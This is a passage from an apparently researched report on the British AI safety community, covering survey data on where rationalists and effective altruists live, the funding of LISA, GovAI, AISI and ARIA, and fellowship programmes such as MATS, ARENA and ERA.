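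This is one person's account, and someone who had lived in London for years might have had more invitations. Surveys of both movements give some firmer evidence.

| Survey | Living in Britain | Living in the United States | Americans per Briton |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, 2022 | 10.8% | 51.1% | 4.8 |
| LessWrong, 2023 | 6.2% | 49.6% | 8.1 |
| LessWrong, 2024 | 6.9% | 49.3% | 7.1 |
| Effective altruism, 2020 | 14% | 39% | 2.8 |
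| Effective altruism, 2024 | 13.5% | 34.4% | 2.5 |

The United States has about five times Britain's population. Per capita, Britain had about twice as many respondents as the United States in the 2024 EA survey, but fewer in that year's LessWrong survey. This fits what the visitor noticed.

The LessWrong figures are weak, though. The British share comes from 19 people in 2024 and 20 in *2022 Survey Results*, when Britain had about as many respondents as expected for its population. The survey had 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 279 in 2024. The number depends largely on how hard the organisers advertise the survey, and keen contributors are more likely to fill it in. In the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025), the organiser still calls the demographic answers "our best view into who’s using the site", and may well be right. But the answers give countries, not cities,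 so they can't show whether London has fewer rationalists than Berkeley.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs a survey that asks effective altruists which city they live in. Its *EA Survey 2020* put 6.3 per cent of respondents in the Bay Area and 5.6 per cent in London. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* put 6.7 per cent in London and 5.7 per cent in the Bay Area, a difference of about twenty people in a survey of 2,078. Elsey and Moss warn that an energetic local organiser can raise a city's numbers by persuading more people to answer, so it would be rash to say that London had overtaken the Bay Area.

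The survey is more useful on how committed people are. In Britain 41 per cent of respondents called themselves highly engaged, against 24 per cent in the United States. The figure was 49 per cent in London and 72 per cent in Oxford, and Britain's was still higher than America's when Elsey and Moss excluded Oxford. London may have lacked rationalist parties, but Britain had many people who were highly committed to effective altruism. About a third of the respondents in Britain came from another country, however, compared with an eighth of those in the United States.

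Only 26 per cent of respondents in Britain and 22 per cent in the United States belonged to a local EA group. Long-standing members may stop going to meetings once they have friends and jobs in the movement. If so, where they work matters more than the local group.

### Offices in place of houses

A month after the visitor's comment, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened its shared office. London's researchers are scattered across a much bigger city than Berkeley, and LISA gave some of them a place to meet without living together. It offered desks at all hours, lunch and dinner, regular socials, and help with visas and accommodation. The office's long-term residents paid rates that depended on their circumstances.

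Fox and colleagues founded LISA partly for people who couldn't or wouldn't move to the Bay Area. They thought London's officials, companies and researchers deserved better "community infrastructure", and they wanted residents to be able to get help with a piece of software or find someone to spend ten minutes attacking their latest idea. A Berkeley researcher might get the same help from a housemate, but LISA's residents can go home, so they don't have to live with a colleague they've fallen out with over Anthropic.

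The founders also wanted residents to work on many different research agendas, so that the agendas wouldn't all fail together. The arithmetic is on their side. Suppose ten researchers try ten independent approaches, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If all ten try the same approach, the chance is still only 10 per cent. Fox and colleagues accepted the consequence that some of the ideas at LISA ought to fail, and they promised to guard against groupthink.

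It is less clear that LISA's way of choosing residents would produce this variety. Its team drew on their experience of selecting people for MATS, the Berkeley-based fellowship, and asked MATS mentors for references where they could. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, was on LISA's founding team. Applicants needed both research competence and "cultural fit". This process can admit people who work on different projects but learned from the same teachers how to judge a project.

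LISA's founders presented it as the same kind of institution as Constellation and FAR Labs, not as an alternative to Berkeley, and they planned partnerships in California. Their early speakers included Stuart Russell from Berkeley, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, and two researchers from Google DeepMind. On this evidence, LISA brought a Californian kind of office to London, along with some of the Californians' contacts. But the founders were describing their hopes, and the projects that residents later chose would be better evidence of whether the office had its own character.

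Oxford had a shared building earlier. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report* (2024) lists Trajan House, near the railway station, as the registered office of the charity that was then the legal parent of several EA organisations. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute also worked there until it closed, so for a few years philosophers who studied extinction shared a building with people who recruited students to prevent it. In 2022 Effective Ventures also bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house outside the city, as a venue for workshops and conferences, something like Lighthaven, but it put the house up for sale two years later.

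Blackpool is an even stronger example of communal living in Britain. In 2018 a British effective altruist opened a former hotel in the town, in north-west England, and offered free or cheap board and lodging to people studying or working on the movement's causes, including AI safety. When Rethink Priorities compared cities by the number of effective altruists per head in 2019, Blackpool came third after Oxford and Cambridge, presumably because of the hotel. Blackpool isn't part of the British hub, and the hotel had room for only a few dozen people, but its guests lived and worked in the same building, a closer arrangement than most people in Berkeley have.

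### Whether to leave Berkeley

The rationalists have argued for years about Berkeley's advantages and dangers. The pandemic gave them a rare chance to move, because many of the group houses had emptied and people could work from anywhere. *The rationalist community’s location problem* (2020) asked readers to propose somewhere better. It listed London, Oxford, Blackpool, Prague, a castle and a private island among the usual suggestions.

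One commenter thought the Bay Area was a terrible place to live but a good place to get things done. The commenter argued that MIRI could more easily persuade a top programmer to move there than to Blackpool, that effective altruists could meet professors from Berkeley and Stanford, and that occasional LessWrong readers were more likely to live nearby already. Another commenter replied that if the aim is to reason correctly rather than to grow, what is good for the movement may be bad for its ideas, and "living in a social bubble can easily be a negative for actual truth-seeking".

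Someone else pointed out a danger in moving to a small town. If the only interesting people there are rationalists, a member who begins to have doubts can't gradually move into another circle of friends, so she has to either stay or leave. A very large city like London makes it easier to change your mind slowly.

Six weeks later the original poster concluded that the community should stay, but that if it had to leave the country it should go to Oxford, which had Bostrom, an established culture of people who worried about existential risk, and a train to London. The poster would have moved everybody there by magic, but people have leases, jobs and friends. When the poster's household tried to name rationalists who would follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire, they could think of five. MIRI later considered Bellingham, a small city in Washington state, and gave that up too.

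80,000 Hours moved from Oxford to the Bay Area, then returned to Britain and settled in London, which makes it hard to describe as an extension of any one local community.

A later critic on LessWrong was much harsher about the decision to stay. In about 160 comments on MIRI's possible move, people had carefully discussed ticks and mosquitoes, but hardly anyone had asked what sorts of people MIRI's staff would never meet. The critic thought that people in Berkeley suffered socially if they treated a conservative as an equal, and that this cut safety researchers off from many of the people who control courts, regulators and legislatures. When Yudkowsky appeared on EconTalk, a podcast popular with free-market economists, he gave his usual warning about badly designed optimisers. The critic would instead have told those listeners that companies were about to build a central planner nobody had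 elected.

This is a good argument about allies but a weaker one about uniform thinking. ControlAI's success with peers and former ministers suggests that campaigners in London meet people whom Berkeley's researchers seldom see. But Yudkowsky's allies and Open Philanthropy's have lived near each other for years, gone to some of the same parties, and still disagreed bitterly about whether Anthropic should exist. The 2023 interviews suggest a narrower problem, that people in Berkeley who disagree may keep quiet in front of particular friends and possible employers.

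London may develop this problem too. In 2022 effective altruists debated whether to move their American centre from the Bay Area to the East Coast, and one of them praised Boston for having less of a status pyramid. But this person thought the Bay Area had a pyramid because it was a major hub, and expected Boston to get one as soon as it had an office that everybody wanted to get into. By the same reasoning, London was relaxed in 2023 because it was small, and each new selective office makes it more like Berkeley.

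### The same forums

Most rationalists learn the movement's ideas by reading. In LessWrong's 2023 survey, 73 per cent of respondents said meeting other members was not part of their everyday life. In the 2024 survey, 65 per cent had never been to a LessWrong meetup, but 41 per cent had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's founding essays. A Londoner with no rationalist friends can therefore know the same arguments and vocabulary as someone in a Berkeley group house.

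She will miss whatever people don't write down, such as which results nobody could reproduce, which manager is impossible to work for, and which idea a famous researcher has privately abandoned. So she will probably follow Berkeley's fashions a few months late. She may also judge a paper more on its content, because she doesn't know what the author's friends think of it. In the debate about moving, one member said that organisations that are far apart have to communicate in public and in writing, which helps newcomers catch up.

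Surveys give only a rough idea of whether living far from Berkeley changes people's views on AI. Elsey and Moss found that British effective altruists gave AI risk a somewhat higher priority than American ones did, whereas one might expect the opposite if Berkeley's parties made people worry about AI. Only about one in six of the American respondents lived in the Bay Area, so the comparison is weak evidence about Berkeley itself, but it suggests that people can become very worried about AI without living there.

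A quiet social life away from Berkeley doesn't by itself give researchers new ideas. Distance may have made it easier for Christopher Summerfield's team to compare research on scheming AI to the old experiments that tried to teach apes language, but Summerfield could make the comparison because he is a neuroscientist, with colleagues who remember what went wrong in those experiments. A software engineer who moves to London, joins LISA and reads LessWrong in the evenings doesn't have colleagues from another field, and there is little reason to expect her to think differently from her friends in Berkeley.

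## Who pays for British AI safety

Much of the money for LISA's desks, lunches and help with visas has come from Open Philanthropy, the San Francisco grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The British government now spends more on AI safety in Britain than any foundation does. People who see the British hub as an outpost of Berkeley often start with such foundation grants, but a donor can pay for research without directing it.

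### What a funder can change

A grantmaker has the most influence before any research begins, when it decides which groups will exist. If it backs a plan for one institute and rejects another, a dozen people may spend the next five years on the problems in the winning plan. This influence is very hard to measure because the rejected institute never produced any papers to compare.

Funders also announce what research they want. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend and a list of 21 subjects. A psychologist who studies how people overlook mistakes might find that nothing on such a list fits her work and, perhaps gladly, rewrite her proposal to be about deceptive AI models. A few years later she would have students, software and a reputation in a subject she chose from the funder's list.

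The need to renew grants also influences charities, even when the grantmaker gives no orders. If a charity's grant runs out in the spring, its director starts wondering in the autumn what the grantmaker would like to read in the next application. She may misjudge the grantmaker's tastes and make the charity more orthodox than anyone wanted.

Technical proposals need expert referees, and the field has few of them. If three foundations consult the same twenty people, an applicant whose idea seems odd to those people may be rejected by all three, even though the foundations decide separately.

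A funder directs research more openly when it can change a project someone else proposed, by editing the plan, setting targets or ending the funding if results are disappointing. By this standard, British public funders direct research more closely than Open Philanthropy did at LISA.

### LISA's grants and accounts

Open Philanthropy lists four grants to LISA, which total about $3.44 million. The largest was £1,268,000 (*London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025).

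| Date | Grant | Value in dollars | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | £640,000 over two years | $821,248 | Shared office |
| November 2023 | $237,000 | $237,000 | General support |
| July 2024 | £563,600 | $739,105 | General support |
| March 2025 | £1,268,000 | $1,647,005 | General support |

General support let LISA decide how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy paid the $237,000 from its AI risk programme and the other grants from a "capacity building" programme, which funds efforts to bring more people and organisations into work on global catastrophes. When it explained the July 2024 grant, Open Philanthropy described LISA as a centre that supports and empowers London's AI safety community, and didn't mention any particular line of research.

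The general support grants came eight months apart. An organisation that needs new money so often has a strong reason to keep its grantmaker happy, even if the grantmaker asks for nothing.

LISA's company accounts don't report its income, so it is impossible to work out exactly what share of it this was. The accounts do show that LISA had little in reserve. Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*, a summary of the filings, lists five employees, net assets of £303,000 and about £26,000 in the bank on 30 June 2024.

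A rough estimate is still possible. Assume that the July 2024 grant had to last until March 2025, and that LISA was also spending the £640,000 from Open Philanthropy evenly over two years. In pounds, it was then using this much of the grantmaker's money each month:

$$\frac{563{,}600}{8} + \frac{640{,}000}{24} \approx 97{,}000$$

LISA's net assets would have replaced that money for about three months, or about four if the July grant had to last a whole year.

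LISA also earns some income by charging its long-term residents. But the organisations in its office have included MATS and ARENA, which rely on the same small group of donors, so some of the rent was probably philanthropic money too.

Berkeley seems to influence LISA's decisions more through people than through grants. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists five trustees, and two of them, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR AI, help run organisations in Berkeley. Trustees are responsible for how a charity is run, while a donor who has given general support can do little except decide whether to give again.

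Fox and colleagues also planned to award research fellowships. The fellows would meet LISA's research director every two weeks for criticism and advice, and report their progress every three months. Under this plan, someone in London would direct the research even if an American foundation paid for it.

### Bostrom's institute and GovAI

American philanthropy arrived late in Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 as part of a new school that James Martin, a British-born computer consultant, had endowed. Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official focus in 2016, when Bostrom had already been writing about extinction for well over a decade. Open Philanthropy's money can help explain how large the institute became, but not why it studied extinction.

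In 2018 Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, recommended a grant of up to £13.4 million to the institute over three years. A large part of it depended on whether the institute could hire the people it wanted. Two years later Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from hiring anyone, so it could not grow as the grant intended.

Open Philanthropy also funded Effective Ventures' purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. The house cost about £15 million, more than five times the combined value of LISA's four grants.

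GovAI, which began inside Bostrom's institute, has a wider range of donors. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many individuals who gave online. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian, and Longview is a London organisation that advises wealthy donors. GovAI doesn't publish how much each donor gave. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024 and more than three times the total of LISA's four grants.

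GovAI has also become more American as it has grown. It now refers to its British company as a subsidiary. In 2025 it moved its main office from Oxford to London and ran its first fellowship in Washington. For 2026 it planned a Washington office and more research for American policy-makers. Its donors may have encouraged this, but a group that wants to influence governments would also have its own good reasons to move closer to the US government, which has the most power over AI companies.

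A shared funder might help explain why governance research in London looks so much like it does in Washington. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and it later funded the Horizon Institute's fellowship for AI specialists. Helen Toner, the Georgetown centre's interim director, used to work for Open Philanthropy and sits on GovAI's board. Researchers with the same donors and some of the same advisers may well come to write alike, though having officials as readers would have a similar effect.

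It is hard to tell how far a British grantee could safely disagree with Coefficient Giving, because there is no well-known case of one defying it. Two Californian cases suggest different answers. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, while publishing strong doubts about the value of its research, and it later made MIRI much larger grants. In 2024 Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, stopped funding Lightcone, whose leader, Oliver Habryka, had often criticised Open Philanthropy, though the criticism may not have been the reason. Lightcone survived by raising money from its readers and other donors, which a less famous organisation would have found much harder.

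### The British government as a funder

The AI Security Institute (AISI) started with £100 million of public money, nearly forty times the combined value of LISA's four grants. AISI mostly does its own research, but it also makes grants, some of them for subjects that Berkeley's organisations rarely study. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* announces 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on protecting essential services and social systems, such as hospitals, transport and financial markets, from the effects of AI.

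The AI Security Institute attaches strict conditions to its Challenge Fund grants. Researchers must report their progress against agreed measures and attend regular meetings with its staff. Such conditions are normal for a government department, which has to account for public money, but they give the institute more control over a project than a general support grant would.

AISI's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy put into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The fund has since grown to £27 million (about $36 million), three times that 2024 figure, but it has held only one round, while Open Philanthropy makes grants every year.

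More than 800 applications for alignment research funding came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI chose 101 of them for a second stage and helped those applicants improve their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would be beneficial. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the revised proposals, and 60 succeeded. AISI therefore influenced how about a hundred research teams described and organised their work before any of them received funding.

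The winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, but the three projects that AISI described in detail are all North American. Economists at Yale and MIT will study what rules and incentives could keep an AI system under control. They are particularly interested in memory, because a developer can make an AI system forget something, which nobody can reliably do to a human employee. Physicists at Stanford will test a training method that should make it easier to predict what sort of model will result. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is building a system that checks scientific hypotheses and can act on its own as little as possible.

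The American companies Anthropic and Amazon, through its cloud business, joined the fund as partners at its launch. OpenAI and Microsoft followed in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Other partners include Canadian and Australian public bodies and several American philanthropies. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. The British government hasn't published its own share, which can't be more than the remaining four-fifths and is probably a good deal less.

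OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence how the fund selects projects. This is believable, since AISI had designed the process and received the proposals before OpenAI joined. OpenAI also wrote that it wanted outsiders to explore ideas that might not fit any company's plans. It is still reasonable to worry that applicants know who the partners are and that some would like to work at OpenAI one day, but this worry applies to almost any young alignment researcher, whoever pays for her work.

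The fund's advisers tie it more closely to North America than its donors do. The AI Security Institute lists seven experts who guide the fund's direction and choice of subjects, and none holds a post at a British university. They include Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research in Berkeley, and Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Yoshua Bengio, also an adviser, founded LawZero, which won one of the grants. Nothing suggests this was improper, but the same few people often turn up as both advisers and applicants.

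Public money may also be less reliable than it looks. In February 2026 the government promised a second funding round for that summer. By August the fund was closed to applications, and *The Alignment Project*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. An academic who had hired an assistant hoping to apply would have been better off with a two-year grant from Open Philanthropy.

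### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky science, has supported a more unusual approach to AI safety. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which began with £59 million, aimed to provide mathematical guarantees about the safety of a powerful AI system. Engineers would first model some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and write down exactly what counts as safe there. The AI system would then have to supply a proof that its plan for running the grid stayed within those limits, and a simpler program would check the proof.

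If this works, nobody needs to know whether the AI system is honest, because even a dishonest system can't produce a valid proof of something false. The difficulty is modelling the world accurately. A proof that the grid will stay up doesn't show that the real grid will if the engineers left storms out of the model.

ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) records that the agency has since redirected parts of the programme towards the technical foundations and software that later approaches would need. ARIA expects to make such changes. Its programme directors design their own programmes and can stop projects that aren't working, a way of directing research that few foundations attempt.

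Safeguarded AI is arguably distinctively British, since no American funder had put as much money into this approach, but its origins are mixed. David Dalrymple, the American who designed it, had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and he set out the general approach in 2024 with co-authors including Stuart Russell and Steve Omohundro in California. ARIA's money comes from the British government. American companies are less closely connected to ARIA than to the Alignment Project, though an executive from Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, sits on ARIA's board, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is an outside adviser.

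### Nvidia's offer

In October 2026 the American chipmaker Nvidia promised British AI safety research computing time valued at $250 million over five years. That is about seventy times what Open Philanthropy's listed grants gave LISA, but the two figures are hard to compare because Nvidia is offering no cash. According to Dina (2026), *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, companies in Britain that rent out Nvidia's chips will provide the computing, but Nvidia had not yet chosen the companies or agreed the terms when it made the announcement. Five days earlier Nvidia had promised American science four times as much.

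Researchers at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London will get part of the computing time, and most of the rest will go to other safety researchers in Britain. They badly need it because universities can rarely afford enough chips to study a large model properly. The work will cover the security of AI agents and open models, and will use Nvidia's software for running agents.

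That last condition worried Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who told Koopman that people who work mainly with one company's tools "may produce benchmarks that reflect that stack". For example, a team testing whether agents stay within their permissions might run every test on Nvidia's software. If that software blocks some kind of misbehaviour, the team won't see it, and may publish a test that passes agents that would misbehave on other software. Bandyopadhyay wanted AISI and its department to insist that researchers publish openly and to connect the work to Britain's own plans for testing AI.

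He is warning about a subtler dependence than LISA's. Open Philanthropy could close LISA's office by declining to renew a grant, but its grants didn't determine what the residents measured. Nvidia's offer could affect what British researchers mean by a safe agent, even if Nvidia never asks for anything.

### If American philanthropy stopped

AISI and ARIA would survive without American philanthropy because the Treasury funds them. Most of the professors in Oxford and Cambridge would keep their jobs, since their universities employ them. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, which started with money from a British trust, would probably survive too. Google DeepMind's safety teams depend on an American company, but not on American charity. Without that charity, the Alignment Project would lose some of its partners and become smaller.

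LISA would be in trouble within months unless it found another donor or raised its rents. Established organisations such as Apollo Research could move to an ordinary office, but a researcher just out of a fellowship and without a salary probably couldn't. GovAI would last longer, since it also has money from Tallinn and others, but it could hardly keep doubling its spending. It might drop its Washington plans first, which would leave it smaller and more British.

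Most of what survived would be testing, mathematics and university research. Governance research outside the universities would shrink, and that work is some of the best evidence that the British hub has interests of its own. American philanthropy helps pay for this British speciality, so the source of a group's money is a poor guide to whether its ideas are imported.

The loss would also affect AISI after a year or two, because AISI has hired people who trained at GovAI and some of GovAI's visiting scholars. The government could pay to train such people itself, but until now it has been able to hire many whose early careers American donors funded.

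## Training programmes and careers

Many people who work on AI safety in Britain started in a fellowship, in which an established researcher supervises a newcomer's project for a few months. Fellows learn which questions people in the field respect and what results convince them. If Britain has its own research habits, newcomers ought to pick them up in a London fellowship.

### A place on MATS

MATS, the best known of these fellowships, began in Berkeley. Its first full-scale programme brought 31 fellows to the city for eight weeks to work with seven mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that summer's programme.

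Applicants for the MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 had until 6 September to submit some short essays and the names of two referees, and to take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who passed and wanted to do experiments then took standardised tests of their technical skill and "research taste", the ability to tell which projects are worth doing. After that, applicants chose among streams, each with its own mentors and research agenda. In October the mentors began reading applications and interviewing the people they liked. Mentors and applicants ranked one another, and MATS used both rankings to make its offers in November.

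Her chances were poor. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the previous summer's round, counts about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers. In that round, MATS gave applicants for experimental work a composite score, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* sets out the formula. Research skill counted for half, technical skill for 35 per cent and soft skills for 15 per cent. But MATS multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was only adjacent to the streams she had chosen, and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant from a distant field who scored 80 out of 100 on everything would therefore get

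$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 80 + 0.35 \times 80 + 0.15 \times 80 = 64$$

With directly relevant experience she would have got 80. Only about 600 people reached the final stage, so a 16-point difference could easily decide whether an applicant did. The rule makes sense for a mentor who has twelve weeks and wants someone who can start at once. It also penalises the kind of outsider who has sometimes been useful to the field, such as Christopher Summerfield, who came to it from neuroscience.

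If the physicist got in, she will work full-time from 19 January to 10 April. MATS will pay her $6,400 a month and cover her housing, meals and travel. She will meet her mentor for at least an hour a week, and a research manager will help her manage the project. She can then apply to continue for another six to twelve months. About 80 per cent of recent applicants got this extension, for which MATS offered $7,680 a month in the autumn 2026 round.

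A MATS fellow's mentor has a large say in where she works and what she works on. MATS assigns desks in Berkeley or London "depending on mentor preference". The Alignment Research Center, for example, wanted its autumn fellows in its own Berkeley office. In Anthropic's stream, according to MATS, researchers pitch projects and fellows try them for about a week. Whoever pitched a project then supervises it and makes the main decisions. Some mentors allow more freedom, including one in biosecurity who lets fellows design their own projects with his approval.

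The city is therefore a poor guide to what a fellow learns. If the physicist can't get an American visa, she may spend her twelve weeks in London working on a question that someone in Berkeley set and trying to meet that person's standards. Fellows in London can pick up local habits only if enough of the mentors work there. MATS has announced that most fellows on its main programme are in Berkeley, but not how many fellows or mentors are in each city. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing on effective altruism's main website, says that only "a few" of that summer's mentors were in Britain, but an AI system wrote the listing.

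### London's part in MATS

At first, MATS fellows went to London to finish work they had started in Berkeley. Thirty-six fellows went on to a four-month extension in the spring of 2024. About 16 worked at LISA in London, four in Berkeley and the other 16 remotely. In its retrospective on that cohort, MATS explained that visitors could get permission to do independent research in Britain for six months, while the United States typically limited visits to three.

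Fellows told MATS that they had learned "safety language and culture" in the main programme, and that the extension gave them time to finish experiments and write papers. So in 2024 people typically learned the culture in California and did the writing in London. London may not have influenced them much, since only 58 per cent of those who signed up for LISA worked there regularly. They did visit Google DeepMind's offices and hear talks from Apollo Research.

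London has since become more important to MATS. Fellows can now do the main programme there as well as the extension, and MATS has an office on Central Street with a London director. MATS's *Community Manager (London)* (2026) advertised for someone to organise fellows' social life and look after their welfare, the first such post in the city. Recent extension cohorts have had 70 to 80 fellows. According to MATS's *Program Manager* (2026), the staff who run the extension are hiring in London, while colleagues in Berkeley concentrate on the main programme.

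London is still a fallback for people who can't get into the United States, but an imperfect one. MATS arranges American visas for its fellows but offers no visa support for London, so a physicist from Warsaw would need to secure her own right to be in Britain.

### Programmes based in Britain

Four other programmes train newcomers in Britain. ARENA, LASR Labs and Pivotal all use LISA's office, and ERA is in Cambridge.

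| Programme | Length | What people do there | Who teaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 5 weeks | A course in machine-learning engineering | Its own staff, with visiting speakers |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Write an academic paper in a team of three or four | Supervisors, mostly from AISI, Apollo, Google DeepMind and universities |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks in 2026 | A research project, usually ending in a paper or policy brief | Outside mentors from Britain and the United States |
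| ERA | 10 weeks | A research project on governance or technical safety | Mentors from AISI, GovAI, RAND, Google DeepMind and elsewhere |

These programmes have some ties to MATS. Ryan Kidd of MATS helped found LISA and advises Pivotal, according to MATS's *Ryan Kidd*. Pivotal's mentors have included researchers from Redwood Research and FAR AI in Berkeley.

ARENA publishes the most detailed results. Its course in May and June 2026 had 571 applicants, and 26 people finished. Their ratings of their own skill rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of 10 for designing and running tests of language models, and from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. The evidence about jobs is weaker. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs to go to at the end, but all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were being considered for jobs, and two of those opportunities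 came from being at LISA. ARENA reported that after the previous course, in January and February, four of the 29 participants were in a hiring process, one of which came about through the course.

LASR Labs reports that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Their employers include AISI and Apollo in London, the European Union's AI office, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving. Pivotal has 129 alumni, including some at AISI, GovAI and Google DeepMind and others in doctoral programmes at Oxford and Stanford. Pivotal accepts roughly 3 per cent of applicants to its programme, but its extensions are even easier to get than MATS's. In one recent cohort, about 90 per cent of those who applied for an extension were accepted.

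Every programme, including MATS, has a reason to publish flattering numbers. MATS now reports that 75 per cent of people who finished before 2026 work in the field. It previously reported 80 per cent for those who finished before 2025, but the two groups are different, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that jobs have become harder to find. *Where do MATS alumni go?* draws on a voluntary survey with 123 replies and warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

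### Whether the teaching differs from Berkeley's

ARENA's course is the easiest to compare because it has a syllabus. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spend a week each on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning and evaluations, then do their own project. Much of the material came from California. The early exercises drew on a bootcamp that Redwood Research had run in Berkeley. Newer additions include attribution graphs, which Anthropic developed to trace how a model reaches an answer, and AI control, Redwood's name for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

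The most British part of the curriculum is the week on evaluations, which teaches people to use Inspect, AISI's testing software. Only one of the 26 summer participants named evaluations as their favourite part, while nine chose interpretability and eight chose reinforcement learning. Participants thought they could have learned the evaluations material on their own in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning.

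LASR Labs differs from MATS mainly in its format. Every team must turn a question into an academic-style paper and submit it, and participants spend their first week criticising possible projects before choosing one. This fits the claim that British AI safety is more academic, although MATS fellows publish conference papers too. However, to explain what it means by research ability, LASR refers its London applicants to a guide by Ethan Perez, who works at Anthropic in San Francisco, so they are preparing to meet a standard set in California.

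ERA is the best candidate for a British curriculum. Two of its three tracks are about governance, compared with one of seven at MATS, and its subjects include compute governance, auditing and technical standards. A fellow might ask how a regulator could identify an AI system powerful enough to need supervision. MATS mentors choose their fellows, whereas ERA accepts fellows first and then finds them mentors, as its *About the Fellowship* explains. That should make it easier for ERA to admit someone whose idea no established researcher would have picked.

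The programmes also influence the culture through their choice of recruits. ARENA selects mainly for technical ability and the likelihood that someone will work on safety rather than on AI in general. It advertises through 80,000 Hours and the field's own channels, so most applicants already know something about the subject. Its latest group did include people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics who could have brought new methods, but they had come to learn the field's existing ones.

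### What employers ask for

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Many organisations had money for more staff but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they wanted recruits who could work with little help, and particularly valued research taste. Most preferred people who could run experiments quickly within an existing agenda. But most of the technical organisations expected that within two years AI would do more of that work and people who could invent new agendas would become more valuable.

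Employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague they trusted. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee said, "every professor says their students are brilliant". *MATS fellow selection* similarly found that references from AI safety organisations improved a fellowship applicant's chances more than any other kind, though they were only modestly related to how well mentors later rated the person.

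The need for a trusted endorsement probably does more to keep London and Berkeley alike than any syllabus does. Newcomers in London need praise from someone whose judgement employers already trust, so they have a strong reason to do work that such people recognise as good. Alumni seem to understand this. When MATS alumni described the programme's benefits in the 2025 survey, they mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times.

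Teichman didn't separate British employers from American ones, so it is unclear from the interviews whether employers in London want something different. On governance, though, the same demand could have different effects in the two countries. Employers complained that technically able candidates didn't understand how government works, and said they could learn it only by working there. The examples were American, such as the difference between Congress and the executive branch. A researcher in London who took the same advice would work in a Whitehall department and come back knowing how to brief a minister.

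### Three careers across the Atlantic

Neel Nanda read mathematics at Cambridge and then joined Anthropic, where he studied interpretability under Chris Olah, one of the field's founders. After a period of independent research, he moved to Google DeepMind in London, where he leads an interpretability team. He has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, whom he chooses through his own admissions process.

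Jade Leung, a New Zealander who came to Oxford for a doctorate, moved from GovAI to OpenAI in San Francisco and later to AISI. Geoffrey Irving, an American, went from OpenAI to DeepMind in London and then to AISI, and is now returning to the Bay Area.

All three worked for a San Francisco company before taking a senior post in London. Nanda brought back a subject he had learned at Anthropic, and Irving brought the debate method he had helped invent at OpenAI. Only Leung clearly took knowledge from Britain to California, where she practised the AI governance she had learned in Oxford.

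These careers show that some of the people who set the direction of research in London learned part of their trade in San Francisco. They can't establish how common this is, because a list of careers that cross the Atlantic leaves out people such as a professor who has spent thirty years in Cambridge. A list of jobs also doesn't show whether a person's standards changed along the way, though Irving's reflections on AISI give some idea in his case.

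### Who stays in London

The programmes usually name the organisations their alumni join but not the cities where they live. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* allows a rough count by country. Of the 27 people it lists with their employers, 11 are at British organisations, including four at GovAI and three at AISI. Thirteen are at American organisations, and three are at Mila in Montreal or at groups with staff in several countries. At least four of the American organisations, including MIRI and Constellation, are in the Bay Area, and several others are think tanks that work on policy in Washington. ERA chose these 27 from more than 200 fellows, and the list is partly out of date. For example, it places Claire Dennis at GovAI, but ERA's profile of her lists Microsoft as her current employer.

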